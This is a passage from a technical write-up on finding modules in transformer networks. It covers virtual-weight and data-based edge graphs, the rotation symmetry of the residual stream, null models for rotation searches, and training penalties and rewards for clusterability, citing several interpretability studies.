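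**Normalization.** Normalization divides the residual stream by its root mean square, which differs between tokens and layers. Suppose an earlier neuron with activation 5 has a virtual weight of 0.4 to each of two later neurons. If the root mean square is 1 where the first reads and 10 where the second reads, the earlier neuron adds 2 to the first one's input and 0.2 to the second's. All contributions to one neuron at one token share the same divisor, so they can be compared safely. Comparing paths through different layers is harder, as Elhage and colleagues point out. One could multiply the edges by typical scales measured on text, but the graph would then depend on data.

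A later layer can erase what an earlier one wrote. Suppose a ReLU neuron writes a positive value along (1, 0), and a second neuron reads along (1, 0) and writes along (−1, 0). The second neuron cancels the first, so a third neuron that reads along (1, 0) in a later layer receives nothing. But the graph ignores signs and has an edge of strength 1 between each pair of these neurons, so they look like a tight cluster. Elhage and colleagues found some evidence of such erasing in real models, including MLP neurons whose read and write vectors point in nearly opposite directions.

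Two units can have a large virtual weight between them and never be active together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured how often large virtual weights matter. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization, and replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 learned features that were easier to interpret. The resulting model had about 331 million virtual weights connecting tokens, positions, features and outputs.

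The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favors the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, the prediction gets worse. Turner and colleagues attribute such interference weights to the narrow residual stream, which forces unrelated units to overlap. They estimated how much each weight changes the model's output on real text, then deleted the weights with the least effect. Removing 70% of the virtual weights this way raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. Deleting the smallest weights instead did much more damage at every level of pruning, so the size of an edge is a poor guide to its importance.

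Large weights are sometimes informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights lead to sensible continuations and improve the predictions. In GPT-2 small, neuron pairs with an absolute cosine of at least 0.5 tend to be active together on natural text, with a median absolute correlation of 0.31, versus 0.03 for random pairs. Very strong neuron connections may therefore be more reliable than the example of "IN" suggests, although a correlation doesn't show that one neuron drives the other.

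Removing interference does not leave a simple graph either. In a random sample of the tiny model's virtual weights, 47.6% improved its predictions on average. Removing 85% of the weights raised the loss by 0.07 nats and would still leave about 50 million for a model with one layer.

### Edges measured on data

Gradients and ablations measure the connection between two neurons as the model runs on text. A gradient edge is the derivative of the later neuron's input with respect to the earlier neuron's activation, averaged over many texts. An ablation edge is the change in the later neuron when the earlier neuron is removed. Rotating the residual stream changes neither edge, because the neurons behave the same way in every rotated copy of the model.

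Both account for normalization and for paths through intermediate layers. In the erasure example, the virtual weight between the first and third neurons is 1, but the derivative is 0 and removing the first neuron does not affect the third. Circuit discovery, the search for the parts of a model responsible for one behavior, commonly uses a graph whose nodes are heads and MLP blocks and whose edges represent the information that passes between them through the stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes this approach, in which the nodes can also be neurons or learned features.

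The drawback is that the edges, and therefore the clusters, depend on the texts as well as the model. A neuron that responds only to French will have no ablation edges in a sample of English. The edges also depend on how the effects are averaged. If one neuron excites another on half of the texts and inhibits it equally on the rest, averaging before taking the absolute value gives an edge of zero.

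Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) compared several data-dependent measures in *Clustering units in neural networks*, using small fully connected networks. Some of their measures link neurons in the same layer that respond similarly to inputs. Others link neurons with similar effects on the output, or neurons whose effects on the loss depend on each other. For the last kind, the edge is the averaged second derivative

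|average of ∂²L / ∂hᵢ∂hⱼ|

where L is the loss and hᵢ and hⱼ are the two activations. Measures based on inputs mostly agreed with one another about the clusters, and so did measures based on outputs, but there was little agreement between the two families. A network may therefore have no single correct set of modules, even without any ambiguity about the basis.

Correlations between activations require less computation. Hod and colleagues used squared rank correlations as an alternative to weights in image networks. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) links two neurons in a transformer if their absolute correlation over 1,000 contexts exceeds 0.1. At that sample size, about one in 600 unrelated pairs would exceed the threshold by chance if activations were roughly Gaussian. But two neurons that respond to the same words can be correlated without any connection between them.

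One can also combine the two kinds of evidence by multiplying each virtual weight by a measure of how often its two units are active together. Turner and colleagues describe an earlier method of this type, expected residual attribution, as a substitute for measuring each weight's effect on the output that takes less compute. With neurons or learned features as nodes, these edges are the same in every rotated copy, and edges between units that are never active together on the text have zero weight.

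## Searching for a basis or training the model into one

Graphs of virtual weights leave out the residual stream, so they can't show which parts of the stream a group of neurons uses. Keeping stream coordinates as nodes requires a reason to prefer one set of axes over another. One can search for the rotation of a trained model's stream that makes its clusters clearest, or train a model so that its stored axes become meaningful.

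### The best score over all rotations

A model's best n-cut is defined here as the lowest n-cut among all its rotated copies. Rotating a model by R₀ and then by R is the same as rotating it by RR₀, and as R runs through all rotations, so does RR₀. A model and its rotated version therefore have the same set of copies and the same best n-cut. In the four-wire example, the n-cut in the stored axes is 0 for one version and 1 for the other, but the best n-cut is 0 for both.

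Rotating the stream and then sorting its coordinates into groups amounts to dividing the stream into orthogonal subspaces. If edges are squared weights, a neuron with weight vector w connects to a group of coordinates with total strength ‖Pw‖², where P is the projection onto the group's subspace. This total depends only on the subspace, whereas a total of absolute weights also depends on the axes chosen inside it.

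Squared weights also allow a simple search. For two groups:

1. Start with any division of the neurons. Add up wwᵀ over all read and write vectors in the first group to get M₁, and do the same for the second group to get M₂.
2. If P projects onto the first group's subspace, the edge strength inside the two groups is tr(PM₁) + tr((I − P)M₂) = tr M₂ + tr(P(M₁ − M₂)). This is largest when P projects onto the eigenvectors of M₁ − M₂ with the largest eigenvalues. Taking exactly half of the eigenvectors keeps the search from putting the whole stream into one group.
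3. Move each neuron to the group whose subspace contains more of the squared length of its vectors.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until no neuron moves.

No round can lower the share of strength inside the groups, but the search may stop at a local optimum. It should therefore run from many starting points, and even then the best result is only an upper bound on the lowest possible n-cut.

### When the separation is exact

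If a model separates perfectly, joint block diagonalization can find the subspaces without trial and error. It searches for one rotation R that makes many matrices block-diagonal at once, with the same blocks in each. A neuron with write vector u and read vector v has the matrix A = uvᵀ, which becomes RARᵀ after the rotation. The rotated matrix is block-diagonal only if the rotated u and v both lie within the same block.

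The rotation comes from solving the linear equations XA = AX, one for each neuron's matrix A, for a symmetric matrix X. A neuron satisfies its equation exactly when u and v are eigenvectors of X with the same eigenvalue. Multiples of the identity always work, because every vector is an eigenvector of the identity. If any other X works, its eigenspaces are orthogonal subspaces, and each neuron reads from and writes to the same eigenspace. An attention head also meets the condition if all its read and write vectors lie in one eigenspace.

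Suppose one neuron reads and writes along (0.6, 0.8) and another along (−0.8, 0.6). Any X with these two directions as eigenvectors satisfies the equations, so the model separates, although neither neuron lies along a stored axis. If a third neuron reads and writes along (1, 0), that direction must also be an eigenvector. It is a mixture of the other two, so their eigenvalues must be equal. X is then a multiple of the identity, and no rotation separates the model.

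Trained weights will almost never satisfy the equations exactly, so one can instead minimize the sum of ‖XA − AX‖² over all neurons, where X is a symmetric matrix with trace zero and a fixed norm. For GPT-2 small, X has 295,296 independent entries. This is a large but ordinary eigenvalue problem, so every local minimum is a global one. Rotating the model doesn't change the minimum value.

Like spectral clustering, this method solves an easier version of the original problem. If the eigenvalues of X spread out instead of forming clear groups, someone has to decide where to divide them. A direction that hardly any neuron uses can also produce a small minimum, just as a nearly disconnected node can produce a low n-cut.

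### Clusters that a search finds in noise

A rotation of GPT-2 small's residual stream has 294,528 free parameters. Dividing the stream into two subspaces of equal dimension still leaves 147,456, even if squared weights make the choice of axes within each subspace irrelevant. With that much freedom, a search can find apparent clusters in weights that have none.

For example, suppose the 3,072 neurons of one layer read along random directions, all with vectors of length 1, and a coin toss assigns each neuron to one of two groups. In the stored axes, the best assignment of coordinates gives an n-cut of about 0.98 with squared weights. If the stream can also rotate, step 2 of the search lowers the n-cut to about 0.59, according to random matrix theory. About 71% of the edge strength then lies inside these random groups, and regrouping the neurons would raise this share further.

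The effect is weaker for a whole model, because the same rotation has to work for every layer. With random read and write vectors for all 36,864 MLP neurons of GPT-2 small, and groups again assigned by coin toss, choosing the rotation lowers the n-cut from about 0.99 to 0.91. This drop is still far larger than the spread among shuffled copies, which was so small that it produced the large Z-scores in earlier sections.

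The null models must therefore go through the same search, with the same number of starting points. Rotated copies can't serve as null models here, since they all have the same best n-cut. Rotating each read matrix and write matrix separately, as for virtual weights, tests whether the layers share subspaces. Replacing every vector with a random one of the same length tests for any structure at all. Most trained models would probably pass that second test just because their neurons use a few common directions more than others.

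One can also hold out half of the neurons, choose the subspaces using the rest, and measure how well the held-out neurons fit them. If the vectors are random, a held-out read vector will have on average about 52% of its squared length in whichever half of the stream contains more of it, the same as for two subspaces chosen at random. A much higher share would mean that the subspaces describe the layer and not just the neurons used to find them.

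### Bases computed from data

A smaller search leaves less room for overfitting, and some methods avoid the search by computing the axes from the model's activations. The simplest choice is the stream's principal components. Like axes computed from a token table, they rotate with the model, except that their signs are arbitrary and components with equal variance aren't uniquely determined. But principal components depend only on how much the stream varies along each direction. If two groups of neurons use two signals of equal variance, the components can lie anywhere in the plane of those signals, including halfway between them.

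Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, also took into account what the next layer does with each direction. Their method starts at the last layer and works backwards. At each earlier layer, it applies two transformations:

1. Center the activations, rotate them to their principal components, drop directions with almost no variance, and rescale the rest to variance 1.
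2. Compute the derivative of every feature in the next layer with respect to every direction in this one, for every data point. Stack these derivatives into one tall matrix, take its singular value decomposition, and rotate to the right singular vectors. Drop directions with almost no effect and rescale the others by their singular values.

The resulting axes are ranked by their effect on the next layer and should also make the connections between layers sparse. Because the basis differs from layer to layer, the method also draws edges for what the residual stream carries from one layer to the next. It computes the strength of each edge with integrated gradients, which add up the effect of one feature on another as the input grows from zero to its actual value, and then takes the root mean square of these effects over the data.

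This basis is unchanged by more transformations than principal components are. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, state that the version in their theory is unchanged by any invertible linear map of the activations, usually apart from reflections of the axes. This is because step 1 removes any stretching, so the rescaled activations before and after such a map differ only by a rotation, which step 2 removes. This is more invariance than the symmetry of the residual stream requires in a model with RMSNorm.

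The same theory offers a reason to expect modules. A free direction is a way to change the weights without changing what the network computes. If two modules don't interact, moving along a free direction in one leaves the other's free directions intact, so the network has the free directions of both. Interactions can remove some of this freedom. According to singular learning theory, training is biased towards solutions with more freedom, which would favor modular networks. Bushnaq and colleagues present this as a heuristic argument and acknowledge that non-modular solutions might be far more numerous.

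*The Local Interaction Basis* reports better results on small networks than on language models. It measures sparsity by how many edges a network needs to keep its performance.

| Network | Compared with principal components | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, addition modulo 113 | fewer edges across attention in 5 of 5 runs, across the MLP in 3 of 5 | matched the network's frequencies in a hand-picked run, less clearly in others |
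| MLP, CIFAR-10 photographs | fewer edges in every layer of all 5 runs | one path of features that tells animals from vehicles |
| GPT-2 small | slightly fewer edges in most MLP layers and some early attention layers | no evidence |

In the image network, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. Setting the animal-or-vehicle feature to its average value for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that the network uses the feature to tell animals from vehicles. In GPT-2, the team could remove 80% to 95% of the edges in either basis before the loss rose by 0.1. The first four directions mainly encoded a token's position in the text, and the others were hard to interpret.

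Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the method failed on language models because it assumes at most one feature per dimension. If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis. This limits any search over rotations, although groups of features could still occupy separate subspaces. The negative result also covers only one basis, and another rotation might separate GPT-2 better.

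### Subspaces for separate functions

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched directly for subspaces with separate functions. They transform a network's activation vector h into Qh and divide the result into three blocks, one for each of two functions and one for everything else. Q comes from one of three families, each containing the previous one: permutations, which only reorder the coordinates; orthogonal matrices, which can also rotate them; and general invertible matrices, which can also stretch and shear them.

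They tested the subspaces by double dissociation, a standard of evidence from neuroscience. Removing each subspace should damage only its own function. Their index of double dissociation is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended ones, or zero if the difference is negative. In one set of networks, accuracy was 0.872 on both motion and color before any removal. Removing the "motion" subspace lowered it to 0.508 on motion and 0.836 on color, and removing the "color" subspace lowered it to 0.558 on color and 0.846 on motion. The intended drops are 0.364 and 0.314 and the unintended ones 0.036 and 0.026, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28.

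The main experiment used recurrent networks, which update a hidden state of 256 units at each time step. Each network learned 11 tasks. The test compared two of them, responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus and judging which of two stimuli is stronger. With softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU, groups of single units gave an index of 0.59, and a rotation raised it to 0.73. With tanh, the index was 0.00 for single units, 0.08 for the best permutation found, 0.37 for a rotation and 0.47 for an invertible map.

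The tanh acts on each unit separately, so the units of these networks form a privileged basis, unlike the coordinates of the residual stream. The two functions still lie along other directions, so a network can have modules that are not visible in the basis its architecture privileges.

The controls show how to check a flexible search. In the motion and color networks, the learned invertible maps had an average index of 0.261, while random maps with the same amount of stretching reached only 0.0009. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the correct answers and repeated the whole optimization, the index was 0.010. The search was also expected to fail on pairs of tasks that share much of their computation, and it did, with a best result of 0.052.

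In the same networks, permutations and rotations gave an index near zero, and only general invertible maps worked. This matters for transformers because a general invertible map is not a symmetry of a normalized stream. Subspaces that meet at an angle other than 90 degrees can be functionally separate, but no rotation of the model will place them in separate groups of coordinates.

For language models, the two functions were syntax and meaning. The training data contained 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a sentence with the same grammatical structure but different words. For each of 627 new sentences, the test used each subspace to retrieve the right kind of match from among 70 of the wrong kind. The scores below are the intended subspace's accuracy minus the other's, divided by the intended subspace's accuracy.

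| Model | Function | Permutation | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Pythia 160M | meaning | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Pythia 410M | meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| GPT-2 XL | meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Rotations separate syntax from meaning far better than any grouping of the stored coordinates the search found. De Varda and colleagues likewise found that most of the structure a single axis could capture lies along other directions. A poor score in the stored axes is therefore only weak evidence that a language model lacks separable subspaces.

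But the result separates activations, not weights. The retrieval scores would be the same even if a single neuron read from and wrote to both the syntax and meaning subspaces. If most neurons did this, the n-cut would be high even in the best rotated basis. The language-model test also involves no ablation, so it shows where information can be found but not which computations depend on it. The two differed in the recurrent motion and color networks, where single directions predicted the strength of the motion and color signals well, yet removing one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

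### How a small penalty can choose the axes

Training offers a way to make the weights themselves line up with the axes. Developers often add a penalty to the task loss, so that the model minimizes

task loss + λ · penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a model with full rotation symmetry, which during training rules out separate normalization gains, the task loss is the same for all rotated copies. Among these copies, the one with the smallest penalty therefore has the smallest total, however small λ is. A smaller λ only makes the turn slower, because nothing in the task loss opposes it.

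If one neuron writes along a unit vector at angle θ to the first axis and a later neuron reads along the same vector, their dot product is 1 at every angle, so the task loss doesn't depend on θ. An L1 penalty on either vector is |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is 1 along an axis and 1.41 halfway between two axes, so even a weak L1 penalty favors alignment with the axes. The L2 penalty is cos²θ + sin²θ, which is always 1. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks all weights in proportion to their size, therefore doesn't favor alignment.

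Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) set a precedent with a smaller symmetry in *Seeing is Believing*. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the loss or the most popular penalties, and they conjecture that this is why artificial networks are less modular than brains. Their method assigns each neuron a position in space, penalizes long connections more than short ones, and swaps neurons during training to shorten the connections. Reordering neurons changes only where the clusters appear in the layout, whereas rotating the stream can change the n-cut.

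Oskin's experiments in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* suggest that transformers can readily be trained into an arbitrary basis. Before training each model on about 8.9 billion tokens, he drew a random basis for the stream. A loss term then pushed the stream's coordinates in that basis to be uncorrelated, in the sense that the average product of any two different coordinates is zero. The term applied to the layers that process concepts, before those that produce the answer. The trained models used the basis in every layer where the term applied, and the result did not depend on the few largest directions. Their performance on later tests was unchanged.

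Rotating the residual stream can meet most of this requirement. At any single layer, rotating to the principal components makes the coordinates uncorrelated. One rotation can't do this exactly for several layers unless they share the same principal components, so the models probably had to change in other ways too. The experiment shows that a training penalty can make an arbitrary basis statistically special, so tests for privileged bases need to be interpreted with caution. It doesn't show that the new axes correspond to modules, because uncorrelated coordinates can still share all their neurons.

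Another penalty in the same work required the stream to be perpendicular to the model's output directions in the first half of the network and aligned with them in the second half. The results were much worse. Six of eight runs collapsed, because the easiest way to satisfy the penalty was to stop using many of the model's dimensions. Rotating the whole model preserves the angles between the stream and the output directions, so rotation alone could not satisfy this penalty, and the models had to change what they computed. With a fixed rotation inserted between the two halves, seven of eight runs succeeded.

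### Training for clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, trained networks with a reward for clusterability. They divide the rows and columns of a weight matrix into k groups each, pair the groups up, and compute

C = (sum of squared weights inside the paired groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

Training then minimizes the task loss minus λC, with λ set to 40 in the main results. C is 1 if all connections stay within a group and about 1/k for a matrix without structure. Ordinary training gave low values of C. When spectral clustering split an image network into two groups, C was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. Golechha and colleagues found similar results for Pythia-70m. However, a low C in the stored axes doesn't rule out a higher one after a rotation.

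They tried choosing the groups by clustering the gradients, but the initial advantage disappeared during training, so they divided each side of a matrix into equal blocks of neighboring indices. One side of a transformer's MLP input matrix consists of residual stream coordinates, so these coordinates are nodes and their groups are arbitrary. Filan and colleagues had earlier trained standalone MLPs for clusterability with little loss of accuracy. Those networks have no residual stream, but in a transformer, part of the improvement in clusterability could come from rotating the stream.

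The four-wire model shows the extreme case. With two groups, C is ½ for the version rotated by the Hadamard matrix and 1 for the original. A reward for C would therefore favor undoing the rotation. That wouldn't change the task loss or any neuron's behavior, so the model would be no more modular than before.

Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition perfectly while every component became completely clusterable. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text with a reward for clusterability in the MLP input and output matrices. For each matrix on its own, they recorded the highest C that training could reach without a loss in performance, which was generally higher for input matrices than for output matrices. In a further run, they applied the reward to the input matrices of all layers together.

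The reward for GPT-2 leaves out the attention and embedding matrices, so those can rotate with the residual stream without lowering C. GPT-2's LayerNorm gains limit which rotations preserve the function exactly, but they also create another way to raise C without changing the function. Each coordinate's input to a neuron is scaled by a gain times a weight, so training can shrink the weights on a coordinate that many groups use and enlarge its gain to compensate. C then rises because that coordinate counts for less. Computing C from weights with the gains folded in would prevent this.

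The addition result is similarly ambiguous. In one of the addition transformers that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, the modules mostly corresponded to the separate frequencies the network uses to add. If ordinary training already produces nearly independent parts in such a network, a rotation could produce much of the alignment with the chosen groups.

### Separating a turn from a real change

The appropriate comparison is with the best rotation of a model trained without the reward:

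1. Train two models on the same data, one with the reward and one without, and fold the gains in both.
2. Search for the rotation of the second model that gives the highest C, and allow its neurons to change groups as well.
3. Run the same search on the first model, so that both benefit equally from it.
4. Compare the two best scores.

For two groups, the search described earlier does this, since C is the share of squared strength inside the groups. Only the difference between the best scores can count as an effect of training on the model's structure. Without a search, rotation alone would make a random layer of 3,072 neurons appear to improve from 0.5 to 0.71.

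Ablation provides a second check, because removing a fixed set of neurons has the same effect in every rotated copy of the model. Golechha and colleagues switched off some of the four clusters in GPT-2 small and counted how many the model needed to predict each token correctly. After training with the reward, the model needed only one or two for most tokens. A model fine-tuned on the same text without the reward needed three or four for many tokens. If the ablation removed hidden neurons, rotating the residual stream can't explain this difference.

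However, the difference could arise either because the clusters specialized or because they became redundant, so that any one of them can perform the task. To distinguish these explanations, one must switch off a single cluster and see whether specific abilities disappear. Golechha and colleagues did this for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and found that one cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognizing deer, and another for trucks. This is stronger evidence of specialization than the language-model result.

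Rotating weights that have no special structure also can't create many zeros, because a rotation has only enough free parameters to set about 0.5% of GPT-2 small's MLP weights to zero. A value of C close to 1 in all the MLP matrices would require tens of millions of weights near zero, which rotating an unstructured model can't produce, but moderate values of C are harder to interpret.

The weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues are far beyond this limit. Their training method sets most weights to zero, including those that read from and write to the stream, but doesn't reward any particular clusters. A generic rotation would replace most of the zeros with nonzero values, so their stored axes are not interchangeable with random ones. At least one of these axes, the list-nesting coordinate, has a clear meaning.

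Unlike rotating the residual stream, requiring sparse weights limits what the model can compute. Most functions that a dense transformer of the same size can compute can't be implemented with so few nonzero weights in any basis, so the sparse model has to learn a different solution. Its stream coordinates can be sensible nodes in a weight graph, but clusters among them describe the sparse model, not the dense transformer one might have trained instead. Sparse weights also don't guarantee clusters, since a network with few connections can still link all its parts.
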